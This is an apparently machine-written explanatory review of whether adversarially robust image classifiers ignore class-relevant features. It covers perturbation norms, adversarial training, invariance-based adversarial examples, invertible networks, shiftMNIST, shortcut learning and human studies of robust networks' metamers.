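# Do adversarially robust image classifiers ignore semantic features, and how can this be measured?

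## What it means for a classifier to ignore a semantic feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The list is the ten digits for MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten numerals, and 1,000 categories for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. Training adjusts their settings until they label example images correctly.

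Small, carefully chosen changes to an image's pixels can make these networks mislabel it, even though it looks no different to a person. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caused such errors on ImageNet by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

The main defense against adversarial examples is to train the network so that small pixel changes don't affect its answer. This training can go too far, because changing a few well-chosen pixels can also turn a 3 into a 5, and a network whose answer stays the same under every small change will give both digits the same label. Experiments can test whether robust networks behave this way, but the results are hard to compare without definitions, because "ignore" and "semantic" each have more than one meaning.

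### Scores, answers and the size of a change

Carlini and Wagner treat a greyscale image x as a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. The network turns this list into one number per class, called a logit. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive, add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) become 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier's answer, f(x), is the class with the highest probability, which papers write using argmax.

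A perturbation δ is a change added to the pixels of an image x, giving a new image x* = x + δ. Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. If the brightnesses of a three-pixel image change from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), the perturbation is (0, 0.3, −0.4).

- The ℓ0 norm counts the altered pixels: 2.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
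- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel: 0.4.

Changing the same image by (0.3, 0.3, −0.3) instead gives ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of 3, about 0.52 and 0.3. This change is larger than the other in ℓ0 and ℓ2 but smaller in ℓ∞, so a claim that a model is robust "up to 0.3" is meaningless without a stated norm. The radius, written ε, is the size of the largest perturbation that a robust model is supposed to withstand in a stated norm. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, and later experiments on digits exploit this mismatch.

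### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what has become the standard recipe for a robust network:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the network's settings, y is the label of the training image x, and L is the loss, which grows as the network's output departs from y. The inner maximum is an attack, a search within the radius for the perturbation of x that most increases this network's loss. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts θ to keep the average loss low under this attack.

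Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. This method computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has gone beyond the radius back within it, and repeats. To check whether the search was missing much higher losses, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Their best MNIST network kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46%.

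For the question of ignored features, the most important detail of the formula is that y never changes. The loss always compares the network's output with the label of the original image, whatever perturbation the search picks. This does no harm as long as that label is correct for every image within the radius. But if a permitted perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, the recipe trains the network to classify the 5 as a 3.

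Certified models have the same gap. A mathematical proof guarantees that, for particular images, no perturbation within the radius changes the model's answer, but it does not show whether the answer should have changed.

### The oracle and the two kinds of failure

Discussing that gap requires a true label for images that no dataset contains. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines this label using an oracle, a function O that gives the right label for any input. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) adds a "garbage class" for images that fit none of the other classes, so that smudging a 3 into a scribble does not count as turning it into another digit.

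In practice the oracle is a group of people, so researchers need a rule for combining their votes. Tramèr and colleagues accept a new label only when more than 70% of their panel agree. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for human evaluation of altered images, uses the most frequent human label. Suppose 45% of people call an altered digit a 5, 40% call it a 3 and the rest give up. The digit is now a 5 under the most-frequent-label rule, but the edit has failed under the 70% rule. Edits near the boundary between two digits tend to produce ambiguous images like this, so the choice of voting rule can change the results.

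With an oracle in hand, the two failures have short definitions. Both start from an image x that the classifier gets right.

- A *sensitivity-based adversarial example* is an altered image x* with f(x*) ≠ f(x) and O(x*) = O(x). The answer changed and the true label did not.
- An *invariance-based adversarial example* is an altered image x* with f(x*) = f(x) and O(x*) ≠ O(x). The true label changed and the answer did not.

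Older papers call sensitivity-based examples "perturbation-based". Other papers have since adopted the definitions of sensitivity-based and invariance-based examples, including *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), which restates both in terms of an oracle.

The published definitions of a sensitivity-based example differ in whether they require the true label to stay the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, make this an explicit condition. Tramèr and colleagues follow the custom of the field, which requires only that the perturbation be small and *assumes* that small perturbations keep the label. Where that assumption fails, the customary definition treats a network as wrong for correctly switching from "3" to "5" when the image becomes a 5.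 Robust accuracy has the same defect because it scores every perturbed image against its original label, so a high score may include some of the errors at issue, counted as correct.

Some errors fit neither definition. If an edit turns a 3 into a 5 and the network classifies the result as an 8, both the label and the prediction have changed, but the prediction is wrong.

Excessive invariance is a model's failure to respond to changes that matter for the task. The extreme case, from the 2019 paper, is a classifier that returns the same label for every input. No perturbation can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust in the usual sense, but useless. This example shows why Jacobsen and colleagues want accuracy, sensitivity and invariance reported together, whereas most of the literature considers only the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

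Fixing one failure does not automatically fix or cause the other. The same paper illustrates this with a linear classifier, whose scores are a matrix A times the pixel values, so a perturbation δ shifts the scores by Aδ. The largest singular value of A is the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any input, and it determines how strongly the scores can react. The classifier misses a perturbation entirely if it lies in the null space of A, the set of perturbations for which Aδ = 0. A matrix can have a large null space even when its largest singular value is huge, so a classifier can be very sensitive to changes in some directions and insensitive to changes in others, as the 2018 paper reports of ordinary deep networks.

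### One misclassified image, two starting points

If the size of the change isn't limited, the same image can be an example of both kinds of failure, even though they seem like opposites. Jacobsen and colleagues call this a change of reference in their 2018 paper. A toy problem from their 2019 paper illustrates this.

The task is to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on an inner sphere of radius 1 or an outer sphere of radius 1.3. A perfect classifier would measure the point's distance from the centre. The flawed classifier under study computes that distance from only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It is still almost always right on ordinary test points, because the ten missing coordinates rarely contribute much to the distance.

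Suppose a point A lies on the inner sphere and its ten neglected coordinates are all zero. Moving it by 0.83 along one of them changes its true distance from the centre to √(1² + 0.83²), or about 1.3, which puts it on the outer sphere. The classifier still computes a distance of 1 and outputs "inner". Relative to A, this is an invariance failure, because the classifier's output stayed the same when the true label changed.

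The point B lies on the outer sphere in the same direction as A, and the classifier labels it correctly. A shift of about 0.88 moves B to the same endpoint. Measured from B, this endpoint is a sensitivity failure, because the true label is still "outer" but the classifier's answer changes to "inner".

A size limit can decide between the readings. With a radius of 0.85, the endpoint is within range of A but not B, so only the invariance reading remains possible.

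Tramèr and colleagues point out that the invariance definition is easy to satisfy if it doesn't limit the distance between the two images. For a picture of an 8, any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would qualify, because the answer is the same and the true label differs, but this is only an ordinary mistake. They therefore require the second image to lie within some radius of the first. The 2018 paper sets no such limit, and its definition accepts a shared answer as well as shared logits or shared hidden-layer activations. However, its attacks on image classifiers look for pairs of images whose logits all match, exactly or approximately, which is much harder to achieve than a shared answer. Either restriction is reasonable, but a test with neither shows only that the classifier is not perfectly accurate.

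### Two meanings of "semantic"

In the 2018 paper, a perturbation is *semantic* if it changes the oracle's label and a *nuisance* if it does not. Moving a digit slightly left, for example, is a nuisance. Under this definition, ignoring a semantic change is always an error, because the classifier gives the same answer even though the oracle's label has changed.

Much of the field instead uses "semantic" to describe a change in a property that people have a name for, such as colour, shape or style. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), Hosseini and Poovendran shift the hue and saturation of a photograph without changing the objects' shapes. They reason that people categorise objects by shape more than by colour, so a good classifier should give the recoloured image the same label. In Jacobsen's vocabulary, this change is a nuisance, and the classifier should ignore it rather than respond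 to it. Fazlija and colleagues use both meanings in one paper. They introduce recolouring attacks as manipulations of semantic information, then define "semantic preservation" as the most frequent human label staying the same.

A *class-changing edit* changes the label the oracle gives an image. An *attribute edit* visibly changes the image's colour, texture, shape, pose or background, whether or not it changes the oracle's label.

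An attribute edit may change the correct class for one task and not for another. A car is still a car after a respray, so a vehicle classifier should ignore paint colour. For fruit, colour can determine the correct label. *Fruit Ripeness Classification* (Rizzo, Marcuzzo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the "ground truth" for ripeness generally comes from a person following visual guidelines, for example by comparing the peel with a standard colour chart. Recolouring a yellow banana green changes the right answer for a ripeness grader, but not for a program that sorts bananas from apples. Because the correct label depends on the task, no one can tell from the image alone whether a network was wrong to ignore its colour.

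Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, put numbers on this. They studied networks that learn without labels, by giving differently altered copies of a picture the same internal representation. The usual alterations include heavy random recolouring and occasional conversion to grey, which pushes the network to discard colour. They then trained a simple classifier on top of each representation, using images of 32×32 pixels:

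| Colour alterations in training | CIFAR-100 (100 mixed classes) | Flowers-102 (flower species) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recolouring and grey | 59.93% | 30.00% |
| None | 41.93% | 36.47% |

Discarding colour raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on the mixed classes and lowered it by about 6 on the flowers. The drop on the flowers did not carry over to larger images. At 224×224 pixels, the network trained on heavily recoloured images reached 93.16% on the same flowers, compared with 90.29% for a network trained with gentler changes that mimic natural light. Zini and colleagues suspect that shape and texture suffice once the image is sharp enough. These networks had no adversarial training, so the results indicate how useful colour is for a task but not whether robust models ignore it.

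The attribute sense also creates cases where nobody knows the right answer. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) studies models that place pictures and captions in one shared space and label a picture by its closest caption. It counts a prediction as robust if it stays constant while an attribute varies. One example takes a photo of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, and moves its position in that space towards "triangular gyoza". The label changes to "samosa" 77% of the way there. This may not be a mistake, since a triangular dumpling might well pass for a samosa, and the photographs nearest to the endpoint are labelled "samosa". The calculation finds exactly where the label changes, but it can't settle whether the change is an error, because it produces only a point in the shared space and no edited picture for people to judge.

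### Invariance of the answer, the logits and a hidden layer

A network can respond to an edit internally and still give the same answer, so "ignore" must be defined relative to a stage of the network. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) distinguish these stages using pre-images. The pre-image of an image x at a given stage is the set of all images that produce the same values as x at that stage. The paper defines one for each hidden layer, one for the logits and one for the final answer.

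The sets nest. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and nothing else, so two images with equal activations at a hidden layer have equal activations at every later layer, equal logits and the same answer. (The inclusion signs printed in the paper put the last pair the wrong way round, which its own definitions rule out.)

These implications do not hold in reverse. An edit that changes the logits from (5, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 0) leaves the predicted class the same but lowers its probability from 98% to 67%. Equal probabilities do not imply equal logits, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. Equal logits do not imply equal hidden activations either. For example, if a logit is the sum of two hidden values, (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give 3.

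Invariance is therefore a stronger finding the earlier in the network it occurs. If an image and its edited version produce identical activations at a hidden layer, no later layer can recover the difference between them. The network may still encode plenty of information about the edit when only the predictions match, and a different final layer might use it.

All of this assumes exact equality, which experiments on ordinary networks seldom achieve. They search for an image whose activations are close to those of another. Equal activations at one layer stay equal at every later layer, but later layers can magnify a small difference until the predicted label changes, which is a form of sensitivity inside the network. An experimenter who has approximately matched two images at a hidden layer therefore still has to compare their logits and labels.

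## Changing an image's content while a standard network's output stays fixed

Even networks with ordinary training can be excessively invariant, as Jacobsen and colleagues found in a 2018 paper on both MNIST and ImageNet. They tested no adversarially trained model, so their results are a baseline for how much content a standard network ignores before anyone tries to make it robust. Their main experiment measures the invariance of the logits by replacing what a picture shows while keeping all 1,000 ImageNet logits the same.

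### A network that runs backwards

Most image classifiers discard information. Max-pooling, for example, keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Finding a second image with the same logits therefore usually takes a search. An invertible network needs no search, because each output comes from exactly one input, which can be calculated directly.

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built such a network from simple blocks. Leaving out a step that only reshuffles values, each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes two new halves:

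$$a' = b, \qquad b' = a + F(b)$$

F is a short stack of ordinary network layers. To run the block backwards, compute b = a′ and then a = b′ − F(a′). For example, if a = 3, b = 2 and F squares its input, the block outputs (2, 3 + 2²) = (2, 7). Running it backwards gives b = 2 and a = 7 − 2² = 3. This only requires computing F again and subtracting, so F can be as complicated as the designer likes and never has to be inverted. The i-RevNet also replaces pooling with a rearrangement that lowers the resolution by moving neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which loses no information. Reconstructed ImageNet images differed from the originals by about 3 parts in a million, close to the computer's rounding error.

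The i-RevNet still loses information at the end, where it averages the last layer over all positions in the image and reduces the result to 1,000 class scores, or logits. Jacobsen and colleagues removed this step. Their network outputs as many numbers as it takes in and uses 1,000 of them as the logits. They call the logits z_s, for "semantic", and the remaining numbers z_n, for "nuisance". The classifier's answer depends only on z_s. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, which leaves 149,528 for z_n.

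Failures of a poor classifier would prove little, so its accuracy matters. The fully invertible network has a top-1 error of 29.5% on ImageNet, meaning that its highest-scoring class is wrong for 29.5% of test images. The i-RevNet experiments give errors for three related networks:

| Network | ImageNet top-1 error |
|---|---|
| ResNet with 50 layers, a common standard network | 24.7% |
| RevNet, a partly invertible relative | 25.2% |
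| i-RevNet, invertible up to its last step | 26.7% |
| Fully invertible network | 29.5% |

Full invertibility comes with almost five points more error than the standard ResNet. It is a weaker classifier, but still a usable one.

### Swapping the unused variables

The experiment takes two images of different classes, A and B.

1. Run A through the network and keep its logits, z_s.
2. Run B through the network and keep its unused variables, z_n.
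3. Put A's z_s together with B's z_n, run the network backwards, and look at the resulting image, C.

Because the network is one-to-one, running C forwards must give A's logits again. C therefore gets exactly the same probabilities as A for all 1,000 classes, and only C's appearance remains to be checked.

Some freedom to change the image is inevitable, since 1,000 logits can't determine 150,528 pixel values. But C looks like B, so the object that people recognise comes from the variables the classifier doesn't use. If the logits fixed everything relevant to the class, C would show A's kind of object, perhaps with B's pose, lighting or background. Jacobsen and colleagues report that they could change the class-specific content of almost any image this way.

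Their evidence is a set of printed examples. Panels later labelled the metamers of robust networks, but no panel labelled these images, so there is no success rate under either of the voting rules described earlier. Readers can judge the printed ImageNet examples for themselves, but how often the swap produces a clear picture of B's object is unknown.

C is also unusual in a way that isn't visible. In ordinary photographs, logits z_s typical of a dog, for example, occur with the z_n of a dog picture. The swap creates a pairing that the training data probably never contained. It would produce typical images only if z_s and z_n were statistically independent, but both depend on what is in the picture.

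### The same failure in ordinary networks

Invertible networks are unusual, so Jacobsen and colleagues repeated the attack on ResNet-152, a standard 152-layer network that can't be run backwards. They instead used gradient descent to adjust a starting image's pixels, reducing the mean squared difference between its logits and those of another image. This produced images with the content of one class and logits that closely matched those of an image from another class.

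An earlier, similar attack limited how much the image could change. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes how Sabour and colleagues changed an image within a fixed ℓ∞ radius until its activations at a chosen hidden layer resembled those of an image from a different class. They succeeded on four older networks. When they converted the altered activations back into pictures, the pictures resembled the image from the other class.

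The ResNet-152 result is weaker evidence of invariance than it first appears. It shows that two very different images can have the same logits, but not that the logits would stay fixed as one image gradually changed into the other. The search can end close to its starting image, and the result is then also an ordinary sensitivity failure relative to that image, by the change of reference described earlier.

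Vision transformers, a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches, have the same weakness. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) presents pictures of a church, golf carts, a cauliflower and a strawberry that have very similar embeddings, the networks' internal summaries of an image. The classifier gives them all the label it gives a photo of a boy holding a tench, a kind of fish. The embeddings match only approximately, but the match occurs before the logits.

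### What logits carry and what they fix

Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the logits contain only a small fraction of the information people use to tell the classes apart. Two later results seem to contradict this. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructs images from their logits alone, for both robust and non-robust classifiers. It also finds traces of properties unrelated to the class. For example, changing an image's brightness shifts the robust classifier's logits. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examines models that take both images and text. It predicts the number or colour of background objects significantly better than chance from a modest number of the models' highest logits, although the top two reveal little.

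Both kinds of result can be true because they concern different images. Across natural photographs, a particular pattern of logits tends to accompany particular content, and a second program can learn that association. The swap breaks the association by constructing an image that has the logits without the content. Logits can therefore be informative about ordinary photographs but barely constrain what an altered image shows. The phrase "a small fraction of the information" is too strong for ordinary photographs, but the swap still shows that an image's content can change while the logits stay fixed.

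### The diagnosis: enough information is not all of it

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the loss. Their argument uses mutual information, written I(y; z), which is the number of bits by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. With ten equally common digits, the label holds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Because the network is invertible, z_s and z_n together contain exactly what the image x contains, and the label information divides in two:

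$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$$

The first term is the label information in the logits. The second is whatever z_n adds for someone who already knows the logits.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Lowering it raises a lower bound on the first term. Once the logits identify every training label, the first term has reached its maximum of 3.3 bits, the second is zero, and the loss does not reward finding further evidence. But z_n can still contain information about the label, because a zero second term means only that z_n adds nothing to what z_s already provides. If an image contains two independent clues to its class, the network can put one in z_s and leave the other in z_n. Swapping z_n then changes the second clue without changing the network's output.

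The MNIST results fit this account. After ordinary training, a separate classifier given only the supposedly irrelevant variables, z_n, made slightly fewer errors in identifying the digit than the network did using its own logits.

Their remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, adds a second classifier q that tries to read the label from z_n:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_s) + \log q_\phi(y \mid z_n)\big]$$

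θ stands for the settings of the main network and φ for those of q. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The maximum trains q to predict the label as well as it can, and the minimum trains the main network to make q fail. The network can't simply destroy the evidence in z_n, because it is invertible, so the intended outcome is that the evidence moves into the logits. In practice they also add a term that fits a simple probability distribution to the variables, which stabilises training and encourages z_s and z_n to separate. On MNIST, swapping z_n after this training changed the style of the handwriting instead of the digit.

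### What the theorem assumes

A theorem in the paper states when this loss guarantees that the logits capture all the label information, even after the images change in some systematic way. It needs three conditions:

- On the training distribution, z_n contains no label information: I(y; z_n) = 0.
- The change in the images does not put any label information into z_n.
- On the changed images, z_n tells no more about the label in combination with z_s than it does alone.

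Together these force the second term of the decomposition to zero on the changed images, so the logits hold all the label information there is. (The printed theorem equates this with the label information in the *training* images. The proof only reaches the amount in the changed images, which may be smaller.)

The third condition rules out cases where z_n gives information about the label only in combination with z_s. Suppose z_s and z_n each hold one random bit, and the label is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Neither bit alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it. A classifier that reads only z_n would do no better than chance, so there would be nothing to penalise.

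The first condition fails in the paper's experiment. After training with the new loss, a fresh classifier on z_n had an error of only 27.70% on MNIST, where guessing gives about 90%. Fano's inequality, which converts error rates into bounds on information, implies that z_n still held at least 1.6 of the label's 3.3 bits. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the trained network, although the loss did make the digit much harder to predict from z_n.

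### shiftMNIST: removing one pixel

The swap shows that networks don't use all the evidence for an image's label. To measure how this affects their final decisions, Jacobsen and colleagues built shiftMNIST, a version of MNIST with an easy second clue. In the binary version, every training image contains one extra pixel whose position identifies the digit's class. The digit is intact, so either clue is enough to classify the image. The test images lack this pixel, but a person can still classify them easily from the digit.

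Networks trained with cross-entropy made no errors on the training images. Without the pixel, their error rose to 73.8% for a ResNet and 57.1% for the invertible network, compared with 34.7% for the invertible network trained with the new loss. The gap highlighted in the paper is between this last network and the ResNet (printed as 38.33 points, though the paper's own figures give 39.07), but those two networks differ in architecture as well as loss. For the same invertible network, the new loss lowered the error by about 22 points. An error of 34.7% is still very high for MNIST, on which ordinary networks make very few mistakes.

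The textured version places each digit on a background texture. Each class has its own type of texture during training, but the pairing is random at test time. The standard networks' error reached 87%, close to the 90% expected of a classifier that uses only the texture. The new loss reduced the error by about 28 percentage points.

### Is the loss really to blame?

If cross-entropy rewards any sufficient clue, it doesn't explain why networks relied on the pixel rather than the digit. To investigate this, Wolff and Wolff (2022) repeated the binary experiment with a 20-layer ResNet in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*. (They quote the original accuracy as 13%, which matches the textured version's worst error, not the binary ResNet's 26.2%.) They varied how much the training digits differed from one another, from the full MNIST set down to the 1%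 of images closest to each class's average.

With the full set, the network again failed without the pixel. As the training digits became more uniform, its accuracy on ordinary digits rose, and with the closest 5% it classified them fairly well and no longer relied on the pixel. At intermediate levels, it did badly unless it had both clues. The loss was cross-entropy throughout, so the loss alone can't determine which clue a network ignores. Wolff and Wolff argue that networks favour features that cover many pixels and vary little. A digit covers far more pixels than the code, but handwriting varies a lot, while the code is always the same.

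Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, also fault cross-entropy, but for a different reason. In their toy task, the label is +1 or −1 and each input has 300 coordinates: one equals the label, one is a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and the other 298 are noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut matches only 10% of the time. It scored 100% on the training data and below 40% on the test data.

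The shortcut supplies only about 0.53 of the label's 1 bit of information and the perfect coordinate supplies all of it, so a lack of information can't explain the network's failure to use the perfect coordinate. Puli and colleagues trace the failure to margins. An example's margin is the classifier's score multiplied by the correct label, so it is large when the classifier is confidently right. Training a linear classifier with cross-entropy on separable data leads towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A weight of 0.1 on the large shortcut does this for the 90% of examples it fits, whereas the perfect coordinate would need a weight of 1. The classifier then handles the remaining examples by memorising their noise, which doesn't help on new data.

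Their remedy is a family of losses that penalise margins that are too large as well as too small, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. In the toy task with fewer coordinates than examples, they prove that a classifier with equal margins uses only the perfect coordinate. This works because the shortcut is sometimes wrong. In shiftMNIST the pixel is never wrong during training, so a classifier could reach equal margins using the pixel alone, without using the digit. The independence loss does encourage use of the digit, because it penalises label information left in z_n even when the logits already contain enough.

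## Images that a robust network represents alike, judged by people

The evidence suggests that adversarial training reduces, at the hidden layers, the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues found in standard networks, even though it trains a network to ignore more changes. When researchers search for an image that a standard network represents like a photo of a dog, they tend to get noise or something close to the image the search started from. The same search on a robust network tends to produce an image that looks like the dog.

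### Matching a representation from an unrelated start

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared standard and robust networks at the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. They call an image's activations at this layer its representation, R(x). The experiment takes a source image x₁ and an unrelated target image x₂, and looks for a change to the source that gives it the target's representation:

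$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta}\; \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

The search uses gradient descent. The formula measures only how closely the representations match, so any resemblance to the target has to come from the network. Earlier methods of visualising networks often added a term that favours smooth, natural-looking images, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network.

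The networks were ResNet-50s, and the robust ones were trained against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 3, on pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, changes each value by less than 1% of its range. One pair of networks was trained on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine kinds of animal, and another pair was trained on all of ImageNet.

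| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Restricted ImageNet | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Robust | Restricted ImageNet | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| Standard | ImageNet | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Robust | ImageNet | 57.90% | 35.16% |

The search ran for 10,000 steps with no effective limit on how much the image could change. For the standard network, the result often still looked like the source, even though its representation nearly matched the target's. For the robust network, the result shared the target's main visual features, whether the search started from another photo or from noise. This was also true for targets unlike anything in the training data, such as kaleidoscope patterns.

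Engstrom and colleagues also altered images to raise one value of R(x) at a time. With the robust network, this added recognisable features to a photo, such as stripes or red limbs. The robust network's penultimate layer therefore contains information about at least some visible attributes.

The evidence for all this is printed examples from randomly chosen images, which guards against picking only the successes, but no panel judged them. In the one quantitative check, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from the source and plotted the remaining distance to the target's representation. A small change to the source brought the standard network's representation close to the target's, but the robust network's didn't get close until they allowed changes much larger than the radius of 3.

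That check measures how much the image has to change, but not what the final image looks like. Robust training makes a network respond very little to small changes, so the search would have to change the image a lot anyway. The claim that the final image resembles the target therefore depends on looking at the pictures.

When the standard network's result still looks like its source, the result is also a sensitivity failure relative to that source, as happened in the attack on ResNet-152.

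### Asking people which image it resembles

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, asked online workers to judge the same kind of reconstruction. They started each search from random pixels and matched the target's activations in the penultimate layer. The workers then said whether the result looked more like the target or the random starting image. The table gives the share of reconstructions that workers matched to the target. The robust networks were trained with an ℓ2 radius of 3 on ImageNet and 1 on CIFAR-10.

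| Dataset | Architecture | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 5.3% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 9.8% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception-v3 | 0.2% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.2% | 38.8% |

The difference is very large, but the test is easy to pass, since even a brown smear on a green background looks more like a photo of a dog on grass than random pixels do. Nanda and colleagues therefore also asked people to match each reconstruction to one of three photos chosen to look alike. For the robust ImageNet ResNet-50, participants chose correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing, so its reconstructions must preserve much of the detail.

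The CIFAR-10 VGG16 is an exception, and it shows that robust accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network's representations look right to people. Its clean and robust accuracy (79.8% and 48.4%) are within five points of the DenseNet's (83.2% and 52.9%), yet people matched far fewer of its reconstructions to the target. VGG16 also did worse than the other architectures under two variants of adversarial training.

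### Naming metamers, layer by layer

A model metamer is an image that differs from a natural image but produces nearly the same activations at one stage of a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people could recognise model metamers from many layers of each network without seeing the original photos, which is harder than recognising them with the originals alongside. They borrowed the term "metamer" from the study of human perception, where it means a stimulus that differs physically from another but looks the same.

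They made each metamer as follows.

1. Run a natural image through the network and record its activations, A, at the chosen stage.
2. Start from white noise and compute its activations, A′, at the same stage.
3. Adjust the noise by gradient descent for 24,000 steps to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, leaving the network's settings fixed.
4. Keep the result only if its activations match much better than those of randomly paired images, and the network gives it the natural image's label.

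Step 4 matters because an unrecognisable image with poorly matched activations would only show that the search had failed. Feather and colleagues compared each match with a million random pairs on three measures. They also found that the remaining differences in match quality didn't predict which metamers people could recognise.

The task used 400 ImageNet photos, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In earlier laboratory tests with different photos, people classified 88.8% of natural images correctly, and the online participants did about as well or better. Each participant saw only one version of each photo, either the original or a metamer from one stage, so nobody could recognise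 a metamer by remembering its original.

For ten networks with standard training, metamers from early stages usually looked like the original photo. People recognized metamers from later stages less often, and were near chance at the latest stages, although the networks still classified the metamers as accurately as natural photos. Many of these late metamers look like noise. People's errors on them had no reliable pattern, so there is no sign that participants consistently saw some other object.

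Late metamers from four networks trained without labels were nearly as hard for people to name as those from networks trained with labels. Two networks were trained on stylised images to make them rely less on texture and more on shape, but their metamers were no easier to name than those from networks trained on ordinary ImageNet.

Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained networks, using the ResNet-50 and older AlexNet architectures and different radii. All five had significantly more recognisable metamers than their standard counterparts. The recognition rates are plotted by stage and summarised with statistical tests instead of percentages. The effect is large, with the type of training accounting for more than 85% of the variation in recognition once the other factors are set aside. The gain appeared at the deep stages, where the standard networks had failed.

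People still recognised the robust networks' late-stage metamers less often than natural images. A 16-way choice also makes the metamers seem more recognisable than they are, because people can beat chance on a badly distorted image by noticing a vague outline or a typical colour. The averages also combine very different results for individual images. For one robust AlexNet, the printed examples from the final stage range from metamers that everyone named correctly to metamers that nobody did, although everyone had recognised the original photos.

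Two differences between the tests may explain why this result falls short of the 99.5% that Nanda and colleagues report for a robust ResNet-50. People in the Nanda surveys could see the target. The reconstructions in those surveys also matched the penultimate layer, whereas the last stage in the metamer experiments is the classifier's output. The 1,000 output scores can stay the same across a wider range of images than the activations of the layer that feeds them.

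The same pattern appeared in hearing. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words produced late metamers that sounded like noise, and people choosing among 793 words could rarely identify the word. Training with adversarial perturbations of the sound wave made the metamers easier to recognise in four of five comparisons. Perturbing the cochleagram, a picture of sound intensity by frequency and time that imitates the output of the inner ear, helped more, but many late metamers remained unrecognisable.

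### Is it robustness that helps?

Feather and colleagues tested whether adversarial training helps simply because the network sees many altered images. They trained networks on perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones but in random directions. Metamers from these networks were much less recognisable than those from adversarially trained ones. The benefit therefore comes from choosing perturbations that raise the network's error.

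Feather and colleagues tested whether people recognise robust networks' metamers more easily simply because they are smoother. They added a smoothness term to the search for a standard AlexNet's metamers. This improved recognition, but less than adversarial training did, and recognition remained well below that for natural images.

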